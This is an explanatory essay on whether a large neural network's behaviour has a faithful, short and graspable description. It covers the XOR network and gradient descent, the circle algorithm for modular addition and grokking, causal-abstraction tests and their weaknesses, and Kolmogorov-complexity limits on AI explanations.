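# Emergent behaviour in large neural networks and whether humans can grasp a description of it

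## Why full access to a network does not bring understanding

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units. Its designers decide how the units connect, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers that determine what the network computes. Neural networks label photographs, play Go, predict the structure of proteins and, as large language models, write prose and computer programs. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and follow every step of its arithmetic. But this access has so far brought surprisingly little understanding of large networks, and nobody can explain in a few pages how one does what it does.

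Writers disagree on whether an explanation of a network's behaviour has yet to be found or cannot exist. This is partly because they use the word "emergence" differently. Some use it for whatever makes the behaviour impossible to explain, and others for whatever makes an explanation possible.

### A network small enough to write out

In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print a complete network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. It computes the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Every unit in it works the same way. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. Written out, with x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden units and y for the output:

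h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

The six weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2) and the three biases (0, −1 and 0) are the network's parameters, which people often call its weights for short. They stay the same for every input. The values of h₁, h₂ and y are activations, which the network computes for each input. Units that work side by side, as h₁ and h₂ do, form a layer.

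| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A person who looks at this table for a minute can replace the nine parameters with a sentence. The first hidden unit counts the ones, the second comes on only when both inputs are on, and the output is the count, minus two if both are on. This is a complete explanation for inputs of 0 and 1, where the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. That description doesn't hold for other inputs, since 0.5 and 0.5 also give an output of 1 although neither input is 1.

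Jurafsky and Martin set these parameters by hand, but in practice training finds them, usually by some form of gradient descent. Suppose the last weight were −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1) the network would then output 1 instead of 0. A formula called the loss turns such errors into a single number. Here we use the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, so the loss is 1. The gradient of the loss for a parameter is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and for this weight it is 2. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Each further step moves the weight a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, so after twenty steps it is about −1.99. This calculation holds the other eight parameters fixed, whereas real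 training adjusts all the parameters at once, over a great many examples, and gets all the gradients from one backward pass through the network's arithmetic (backpropagation).

Current models do the same thing on a larger scale. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents a toy language model with 4,192 parameters. He compares this with 1.6 billion in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and hundreds of billions in modern models. These models are transformers, networks whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one position in a text to another, and blocks of units much like those described above. A large transformer has more than a hundred such layers.

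### Code that people understand, parameters that they do not

No one has yet replaced the numbers in a large network with a sentence, as was done for the XOR network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) describe this puzzle in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A few screens of code are enough to create and train a network that recognises objects or plays Go at a high level. They understand that code, and so do the students they teach it to. They can also inspect every weight and elementary operation in the trained network and compute any internal value. Yet neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

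The code has stayed short while the networks have grown. Karpathy's earlier program nanoGPT reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes students through his nanochat, which covers everything from raw text to a working chat assistant in a browser. Nanochat consists of roughly 8,000 lines of Python and a little Rust. For $48 of computing, it trains a model about as capable as GPT-2, which cost some $43,000 to train in 2019. Microgpt trains and runs its small model in a single file of 200 lines.

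The length of a network's code has little to do with the size of the network, as microgpt illustrates. One line sets the network's width, the number of values it keeps for each position in the text, to 16. Changing 16 to 160 makes the file one character longer but brings the network to 318,400 parameters.

Training also stores information in the parameters that the code does not contain. Karpathy trains microgpt on about 32,000 first names, and it learns to produce new ones letter by letter. Over 1,000 training steps its loss falls from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing evenly among roughly 11. By then, according to Karpathy, the parameters have captured regularities in the names, for example that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that three consonants in a row are rare. Neither regularity is written in the program. Karpathy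 writes that the mechanism is "fully contained in the 200 lines", which is true of the mechanism for learning and arithmetic. But those lines are the same before and after training, so they cannot account for the difference between a network that has captured the "qu" pattern and one that has not.

The claim that people understand the code needs some care too. They understand it as a procedure: they know what each line does. They cannot read off from it which skills a network will end up with, and at large scale, as Karpathy notes, teams run many smaller experiments to find settings that work at all. What the procedure does give is leverage. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows the recipe can vary it and build networks for new tasks, whereas someone who has only the finished weights can do little beyond the task those weights already perform. (From there they go on to argue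 that networks for hard tasks may have no compact description, and that neuroscientists would do better to study how brains learn.)

Seven years later, specialists still describe the situation in much the same way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Both works are long surveys of attempts to change this, so the agreement comes from people still working on the problem.

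### The parts of a possible description

The field that makes these attempts, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover a trained network's algorithms from its internals. Sharkey and colleagues liken the work to taking apart an engine or an unfamiliar piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Barez and colleagues say the work must include interventions, because a part can vary with some property of the input without playing any role in the output. In the XOR network, for example, the hypothesis is that h₂ detects when both inputs are on. We can test this by forcing h₂ to 0. The output for (1, 1) then changes from 0 to 2 while the other three outputs stay the same, as the hypothesis predicts.

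Understanding a network depends heavily on choosing the right parts to examine. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. In the simplest case the pattern is a single unit. Barez and colleagues imagine a unit whose activation is high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Raising or lowering that activation by hand shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things. Real units are seldom this simple, and many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now tend to look for patterns across many units. Suppose that "blue" adds 1 to each of two units, while "dog" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The first unit then responds to both words, with no apparent logic, but the sum of the two activations tracks "blue" alone and their difference tracks "dog" alone. Some patterns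 of this kind may not match any word that people have. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may represent information in units for which there is no natural human description. If many of the important ones are like that, a list of features could be accurate and still not help its reader understand the network.

Knowing a network's features tells us what it represents, but an explanation also has to cover how the network uses them. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with their connections, that carries out one task. The whole XOR network is a circuit. A standard example from language models is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text) work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier. If a text mentions "Anna Kovacs" and later repeats "Anna", one head has already marked the earlier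 "Kovacs" as the word that followed "Anna". The other head finds that mark and makes "Kovacs" a more likely next word. This explanation covers two heads, and a model may have thousands.

### Faithful, short and graspable

The question is whether a large trained network has a single description that is faithful, short and graspable. A faithful description gives the same results as the network on stated inputs, to within a stated error. A short one takes far fewer bits to write down in some fixed language than the parameters do. A graspable one is one that a person can hold in mind well enough to predict what the network will do and to reason about it. The sentence about counting ones meets all three demands for the XOR network. For large networks, any two of the three are fairly easy to meet, but meeting all three together is hard.

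Take microgpt again. The program fixes the starting point of its random number generator, so that, as the online guide *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains, every run makes the same choices in the same order. The 200 lines and the file of names therefore determine all 4,192 trained parameters exactly, and someone who has read both still has no idea which name the model will produce first. That is faithful and, if the file of names does not count towards the length, short, but nobody could call it graspable. (Whether the file should count is a real difficulty, since it takes up more space than the parameters. An untrained network avoids the problem: a few lines of code and one starting number fix all its random parameters, and they are no help in foreseeing its output.)

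A description can also be faithful and graspable without being short. Suppose a network has memorised a city's telephone directory. The description "It returns the number printed beside the name", with the directory attached, is exact, and anyone can use it to predict any answer, but it is as long as the directory. A person who has to look up every number may not have grasped the network's behaviour, depending largely on how strictly we define "grasp".

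Descriptions that are short and easy to grasp but not faithful to the network are the most common kind, and probably the most dangerous. Most people would guess that an image classifier recognises elephants by their shape. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that such networks rely more than people do on texture, such as an elephant's hide, and that some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The guess about shape would pass many casual tests, since most things shaped like an elephant also have an elephant's skin.

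Understanding a network may not require a short description of it. Lillicrap and Kording think compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding, though they allow that someone may find a way to reason about systems that are not compact. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding without mentioning length, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By that standard, an enormous catalogue of features might be enough if people could use it. The same research can therefore count as understanding under one definition but not the other, so a claim that someone has explained a network means little unless it is clear which definition is being used.

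"Emergence" needs the same caution, because its several meanings have opposite implications for explanation. People call a skill emergent when it appears in a large model and nobody foresaw it from smaller ones. They also call behaviour emergent when it follows from a system's parts but no one can work it out without running the system or doing about as much work, which leaves no shortcut. The temperature and pressure of a gas also emerge from the motion of its molecules, but here emergence helps, because a few numbers replace an unmanageable amount of detail. Lillicrap and Kording discuss the gas example but doubt that it is a good guide to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each cell in a brain may be unique.

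## What counts as a functional description

### Function, algorithm and realisation

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe any machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply them to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. For a network, this is mostly its input-output function. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and the steps it takes to process them. The implementation level covers how the machine carries out those steps, which for a network means the matrix multiplications, with their particular weights, and the chips that perform them.

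Addition modulo 113 shows why these levels need separate descriptions. It works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Fifty hours after hour 100, the clock shows 37. One program could add the two numbers and subtract 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. Another could look up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 12,769 pairs. Both programs compute the same function, so someone who knows only the function can predict every answer either program gives. But that person could not predict what damage to one part of a program would do, or even say whether that program contains a table.

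A functional description states the function a network computes and the algorithm it uses, but not its parameters, so it can be right about the function and wrong about the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which depends only on the results, from explanatory faithfulness, which depends on how closely the description's intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. A lookup table of sums modulo 113 is behaviourally faithful to any network that adds correctly modulo 113, but explanatorily faithful only to one that has memorised the answers.

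Much work on explainable AI explains one output at a time, so it does not aim at either kind of description. A heat map, for example, marks the pixels that mattered most when a classifier labelled a particular photograph. The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that this sort of divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They think we need that functional understanding for purposes such as safety, and they recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out how an organism is organised. Modular addition supports their argument. A heat map for any sum, such as 100 + 50, would mark both numbers as important, so someone could collect all 12,769 maps and still not know whether the network looks answers up or calculates them.

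### A network that adds by turning a circle

Researchers have found the algorithm that one small network uses. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. The network receives two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output. The algorithm has four steps, which we can follow for 100 + 50.

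1. Turn each number into an angle. The network does this at several speeds, or frequencies. At frequency 14, each number n becomes 14n/113 of a full turn, so 100 ends up at 140.2° (after twelve full turns) and 50 at 70.1° (after six). The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: −0.768 and 0.640 for the first, 0.341 and 0.940 for the second.

2. Combine the two angles, A and B, with the rules of trigonometry. The cosine of their sum is cos A cos B − sin A sin B, about −0.864. The sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B, about −0.504. These belong to an angle of 210.3°.

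3. Compare this angle with the angle C of every possible answer, using cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The result is 1 if the angles match and less if they do not. The number 37 also has an angle of 210.3°, so it gets 1.

4. Add up the results from all the frequencies. This network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores almost as well as 37, but the other frequencies tell them apart:

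| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Unlike the real network, the table gives all five frequencies equal weight. The network never has to subtract 113, since an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

No one wrote this method into the network. The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. This pattern alone did not establish the algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the individual steps. The matrix that turns the activations of the last 512 units into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along these directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.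 When the researchers kept only the part of the activations that lies along the ten directions, the network's loss fell by half. Removing only that part raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73).

The fall in the loss is evidence for the algorithm, but it also means that the description differs slightly from the network. The description leaves out some clutter in the network and does the task slightly better as a result. It accounts for about 95% of the variance in the scores, and 79 of the 512 units do not meet the researchers' standard for following a single frequency. Still, the network gets nearly every sum right, so the description gives the same answer in nearly every case.

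Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain why the network generalised late and suddenly, which researchers call grokking. They trained the network on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues computed two further losses throughout training to see what had happened before the jump. The restricted loss measures how well the network does if only the five frequencies count towards its scores. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training sums without those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, which suggests that the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400,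 accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, so the network was already coming to depend on the circle method. Performance on unseen sums jumped only after that, as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, removed the memorised answers.

So the change that looked sudden from the outside had been building up gradually inside the network. The two measures that show this can't be used as a forecast, because both depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. Analysing this one small network also took them a great deal of manual work. Whether sudden abilities in large models have a similar history is a separate question.

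### A test for any proposed algorithm

Nanda and colleagues designed their checks for one particular algorithm, but causal abstraction provides a test that works for others too. On this account, a high-level algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this is what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm.

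The XOR network from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. Suppose it computes whether at least one input is on (P) and whether both are on (Q), and outputs 1 if P is true and Q is false.

1. Match each variable to a part of the network. Here P is true when h₁ is above 0, Q is true when h₂ is above 0, and any output above 0 counts as 1.

2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. We take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source.

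3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. If we do this to Q, then P is true and Q is false, so the algorithm outputs 1 instead of 0.

4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on the base, but overwrite h₂ with its value for the source. Now h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 2, which counts as 1. The two results agree.

5. Repeat this for other inputs and variables, and record how often the results agree. Researchers call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

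The XOR network passes every such test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that passing them doesn't by itself establish where each variable is located in a network. The matching in the first step is therefore a separate claim.

In trained networks the matching is also the hard part, because a variable rarely corresponds to its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set of units, but they did find them after rotating the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to a combination of units. A method called distributed alignment search uses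 gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the best results on the test. This makes the test usable on real networks, but it also means that the rotation has been optimised to pass the test.

### When several descriptions pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a description that passes is necessarily the explanation of the network's behaviour. It used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

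They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. Working in the other direction, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass the interchange test perfectly. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

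These numbers depend partly on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which might not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But the algorithms also differed. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse", and these have different intermediate steps.

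It isn't clear whether the problem gets better or worse in large networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models are much wider and are trained on far more tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are toys, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

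They also suggest some ways to respond. One is to accept several explanations, as long as each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in these experiments that criterion didn't narrow the choice to one. A third is to demand stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

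The freedom to transform the activations before the test creates a further problem. Suppose researchers may use any reversible map, however contorted, instead of only a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, given some further assumptions, every algorithm for a task then passes the test on every network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input, and that some setting of those activations can produce each possible output. Roughly, the first means that a map can compute any variable the algorithm calls for, and the second means that it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. In Marr's terms, passing the test then confirms only the function and gives no information about the algorithm.

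Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem, since they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". With a complex enough map, a simple algorithm for the task reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random parameters. When the map was a rotation, the accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

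Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They conclude that implementing an algorithm in the minimal sense is easy, and that an explanation should also help people predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support, since their map for the mango task had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on. Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps proved strikingly hard to learn, but this seems to fit only one of the three algorithms in the object-comparison experiments. For the other two, the complex maps were close to perfect.

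Allowing only simple maps is not enough to avoid the trouble, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. If we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91. Rotations failed to find such a variable in the model, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions that did well on this swap test. Deleting those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

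The model was apparently not using the "carry" that the map had found. One direction in its activations separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another pushes the answer up or down by ten. The map had joined the two, although they are unrelated when the model runs normally. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because models can sometimes make up for a deleted part. The modular-addition account passes the same kind of check easily, since that network could no longer add at all without its ten directions.

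### Conditions on a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out four conditions that a mechanistic explanation should meet. It should be model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself rather than the product built around it. It should be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really in the network and doesn't just leave people feeling they understand. It should be causal-mechanistic, giving the steps that lead from input to output. And it should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

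The circle method meets all four conditions. It identifies directions in the activations and describes what happens to them at each step, and the deletion experiments could have refuted it. A heat map fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it gives no steps. The carry variable in Llama is harder to judge. It looked like a causal mechanism and was certainly falsifiable, but it seems to have failed the ontic condition, which the interchange test did not reveal. Researchers therefore need several independent tests to find out whether an explanation meets the conditions.

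Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations. If they are right, Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations because the tests are too weak, not because a network has thousands of mechanisms. None of the four conditions requires that people be able to grasp an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms that let a network generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true.

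## How short a faithful description can be

The circle method describes a network of about 227,000 parameters in four steps. Nobody knew beforehand that such a short description existed, and nobody knows whether one exists for large language models. Two recent papers contain proofs that, under certain conditions, any description shorter than a certain length must be wrong in some respect. Both use a measure of length from the 1960s.

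### Measuring a description in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. This can be far less than the number of bits needed to store a network that computes the same function. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 takes about 7.3 million bits to store, at 32 bits per parameter. A table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. The nine-character Python expression (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division, takes 72 bits.

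This comparison depends on what counts as the network's output. If the output is the answer with the highest score, the expression matches the network on every sum the network gets right. If it is the full list of 113 scores, to the last decimal place, a program would also have to reproduce many small irregularities unrelated to addition.

The choice of programming language has little effect on the length of a long description. Putting a Python interpreter in front of a Python program turns it into a program for another machine, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. The interpreter's length is negligible for a description of many millions of bits, but not for one of 72 bits.

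A more serious difficulty is that no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Writing a program that computes a function proves that the function's complexity is at most the program's length, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. We can't test all the shorter programs, because some of them run forever and no general method identifies which.

There is one program of zero bits (the empty one), two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2ᵏ of k bits, for a total of 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ functions have descriptions of at most k bits.

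There are far fewer short descriptions than functions. A function with ten yes/no inputs and one yes/no output has a table of 1,024 rows, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, and we can describe any of them in 1,024 bits by listing its outputs. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁵ of them have a description of 1,014 bits or less, so fewer than one in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its table.

So almost every function is incompressible. But people don't train networks on functions picked at random. Addition modulo 113 is one of the rare exceptions, and the tasks people care about may well be too. We can't determine by counting whether a particular network computes one of these exceptions.

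### Every simplification errs somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to explanations. Rao treats an AI system as a function f, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The best error for each length k is the smallest error that an explanation of at most k bits can achieve. Allowing more bits never increases this error. It reaches zero by the time k equals the complexity of f, because f then counts as its own explanation.

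The central result is that any explanation g shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of f gives a wrong output for at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, but f has no program that short. The theorem is correct, though it does little more than restate the definition of Kolmogorov complexity.

It also doesn't establish how large the error is. Rao derives a minimum only for the worst-case error, which is the error on the input where the explanation is least accurate. If a system answers yes or no, one wrong answer in a trillion brings the worst-case error to its maximum. If a system's output can be any real number, the minimum is zero, because a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one. The minimum doesn't rise in either case as the explanation gets shorter.

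A large difference in complexity can matter very little in practice. Suppose a system has 40 yes/no inputs, which gives about a trillion combinations, and it answers no to all of them except a million scattered at random. Its complexity is more than 20 million bits, since a full description has to identify every exception. The description "It always answers no" takes 160 bits and is wrong for about one combination in a million. That would be an excellent explanation for many purposes, but not if the exceptions were the cases in which the system approves a forged payment.

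Rao makes the stronger claim that average error also stays above zero for any explanation shorter than f. This is false if some inputs never occur. In the earlier example with ten yes/no inputs, the first input might always be "no" in practice, so that only 512 of the 1,024 combinations occur. The system might answer "no" to all of these and follow no pattern in its answers to the other 512. Its complexity would then be about 512 bits, but the explanation "It always answers no" would have an average error of zero.

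The mistake is in the part of the proof that deals with such cases. Rao replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with it on the inputs that occur, then claims that this function plus a list of corrections would be an impossibly short description of f. But the list of corrections can be as long as the length saved by using the simpler function.

Real networks are in a similar position. An image classifier labels every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all such grids look like static. A description of the classifier could be exactly right about how it labels photographs even if it were badly wrong about static. This is one reason to state the inputs on which a description is faithful.

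In another theorem, Rao claims that any explanation of a randomly chosen yes/no function will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, even if it is nearly as long as the full table. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but the claim fails for much longer ones. For example, an explanation that lists the outputs for three quarters of the inputs and guesses "no" for the rest is about 75% of the table's length and is wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. So accuracy improves gradually with length even for random functions.

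Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the inputs change. We can describe one approximately by dividing the space of inputs into cells and recording one output per cell. With ten cells along each dimension, a function of two inputs needs 100 recorded values and a function of ten inputs needs ten billion. This method is impractical for systems with thousands of inputs, but it gives only an upper limit on the length of the description needed. Rao also gives a lower limit for every smooth function, but it can't be right, because a function that always returns 5 is smooth and needs only one number. Rao notes that real data may need fewer cells. If the data have 1,000 dimensions but lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth power.

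Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. Lawmakers therefore have to restrict AI systems to a complexity that people can follow, tolerate some error, or give up on explanations for humans.

The proof assumes that the error stops being negligible once a system's complexity is far enough above what people can handle. It cites the minimum for worst-case error, but that minimum does not grow in this way. The system with a million exceptions also shows that the average error can remain tiny. It does follow that, if a system is complex enough, a law can't demand an explanation that is both simple and right about every input. I know of no sign in Rao's examples that any law demands this.

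Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which allows explanations to contain some error. Rao advises regulators to set a maximum length and a maximum error together for each purpose, and to check that some explanation can meet both. This advice is sound even without the theorem.

### A limit that depends on the answers

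Kolmogorov complexity counts every detail of a function, whether or not it matters. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this makes the complexity of a whole function a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be. They take a simple rule that gives each possible answer a probability, then move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that is extremely hard to describe. The new rule is at least about as complex as that answer, since anyone who has the rule can find the answer by looking for the change. Yet the old rule still predicts almost perfectly. Suzuki and Wang therefore measure the complexity of the right answers instead.

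Their result covers any AI that gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability Q(y|x), which includes language models and image generators. It relates three quantities:

- The log perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), measures how badly the AI does on the right answer. It is 0 bits if the AI gives that answer a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits for 1/1,024.
- The complexity of the answer given the question, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it receives x.
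- The explanation's length counts only for explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use them to calculate the AI's probabilities to any precision.

Leaving out a constant and some logarithmic terms, Suzuki and Wang prove that, on average over questions and right answers:

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the answer given the question

The proof shows how to rebuild the answer from the explanation and a short code.

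1. Use the explanation to calculate the probabilities of the possible answers.

2. Lay the answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, and give each one a segment as long as its probability.

3. Pick out the right answer by writing down a number inside its segment. Shorter segments need more digits. An answer with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits, plus a few extra to make sure the number falls inside the segment.

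4. Combine the explanation, this number and a fixed decoding program. Together they produce y from x, so their total length can't be less than C(y|x).

If the right answers are complex and the AI gives them high probabilities, the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma because a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all coexist. They think complete faithfulness is usually the one to give up, and that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

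The argument treats shortness as necessary for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang answer the objection that a long text is easy to grasp if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They argue that such a text always has a short equivalent, in this case a program with a loop, so the inequality rules out either both versions or neither.

The inequality uses Kolmogorov complexity rather than entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, even though entropy is much easier to work with. The average log perplexity can never be lower than the entropy of the answers, so with entropy on the right-hand side, the inequality would hold even for an explanation of length zero. Suzuki and Wang illustrate the difference with a single question whose one fixed answer is a long string with no pattern. The entropy is zero, since there is no uncertainty about which answer is right. But the answer's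 complexity is about as great as its length, and an AI that reliably gives this answer needs an explanation that contains the string in some form.

The example also shows a weakness in the inequality, which never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can always produce an answer by quoting it, so the answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, which is about 8,000 bits for a reply of 1,000 characters. Anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of that length. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole AI must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one question, but this gives the same minimum of a few thousand bits.

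They motivate the result with much larger numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per parameter, while a person reading English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. This comparison shows that nobody can use the parameters themselves as an explanation, but not that every faithful explanation must be nearly as long.

### A million facts at once

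We can get a much stronger limit by treating many questions as one. Suppose an AI has learned a million unrelated facts, each containing 20 incompressible bits, about as much as a random six-digit telephone number. Let x be the list of all the questions and y the list of all the answers. The complexity of y given x is then about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. If the AI is almost certain of every answer, its log perplexity is close to zero, so a completely faithful explanation must take about 2.5 megabytes. The logarithmic terms come to only about 50 bits.

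The same reasoning applies to explanations that are not completely faithful, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. An explanation that gives probabilities for the answers is itself a predictor, so we can put its own log perplexity into the inequality. Each bit that is missing from the explanation then has to reappear as uncertainty about the answers:

| Length of explanation | Bits missing per fact | Highest possible typical probability of the right answer |
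|---|---|---|
| 20 million bits | 0 | 1 |
| 19 million bits | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 million bits | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| Close to 0 | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. An explanation of 10 million bits could, for example, list half of the facts and leave the rest to be guessed. So for facts of this kind, the error grows as the explanation gets shorter, and Rao's argument about regulation depends on this. The number of such facts in real models has to be measured.

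A person could read even 2.5 megabytes in about 43 hours at the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, but remembering it would be harder. The world record they cite for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, which amounts to at most 233,000 bits. The million facts take about 86 times as many.

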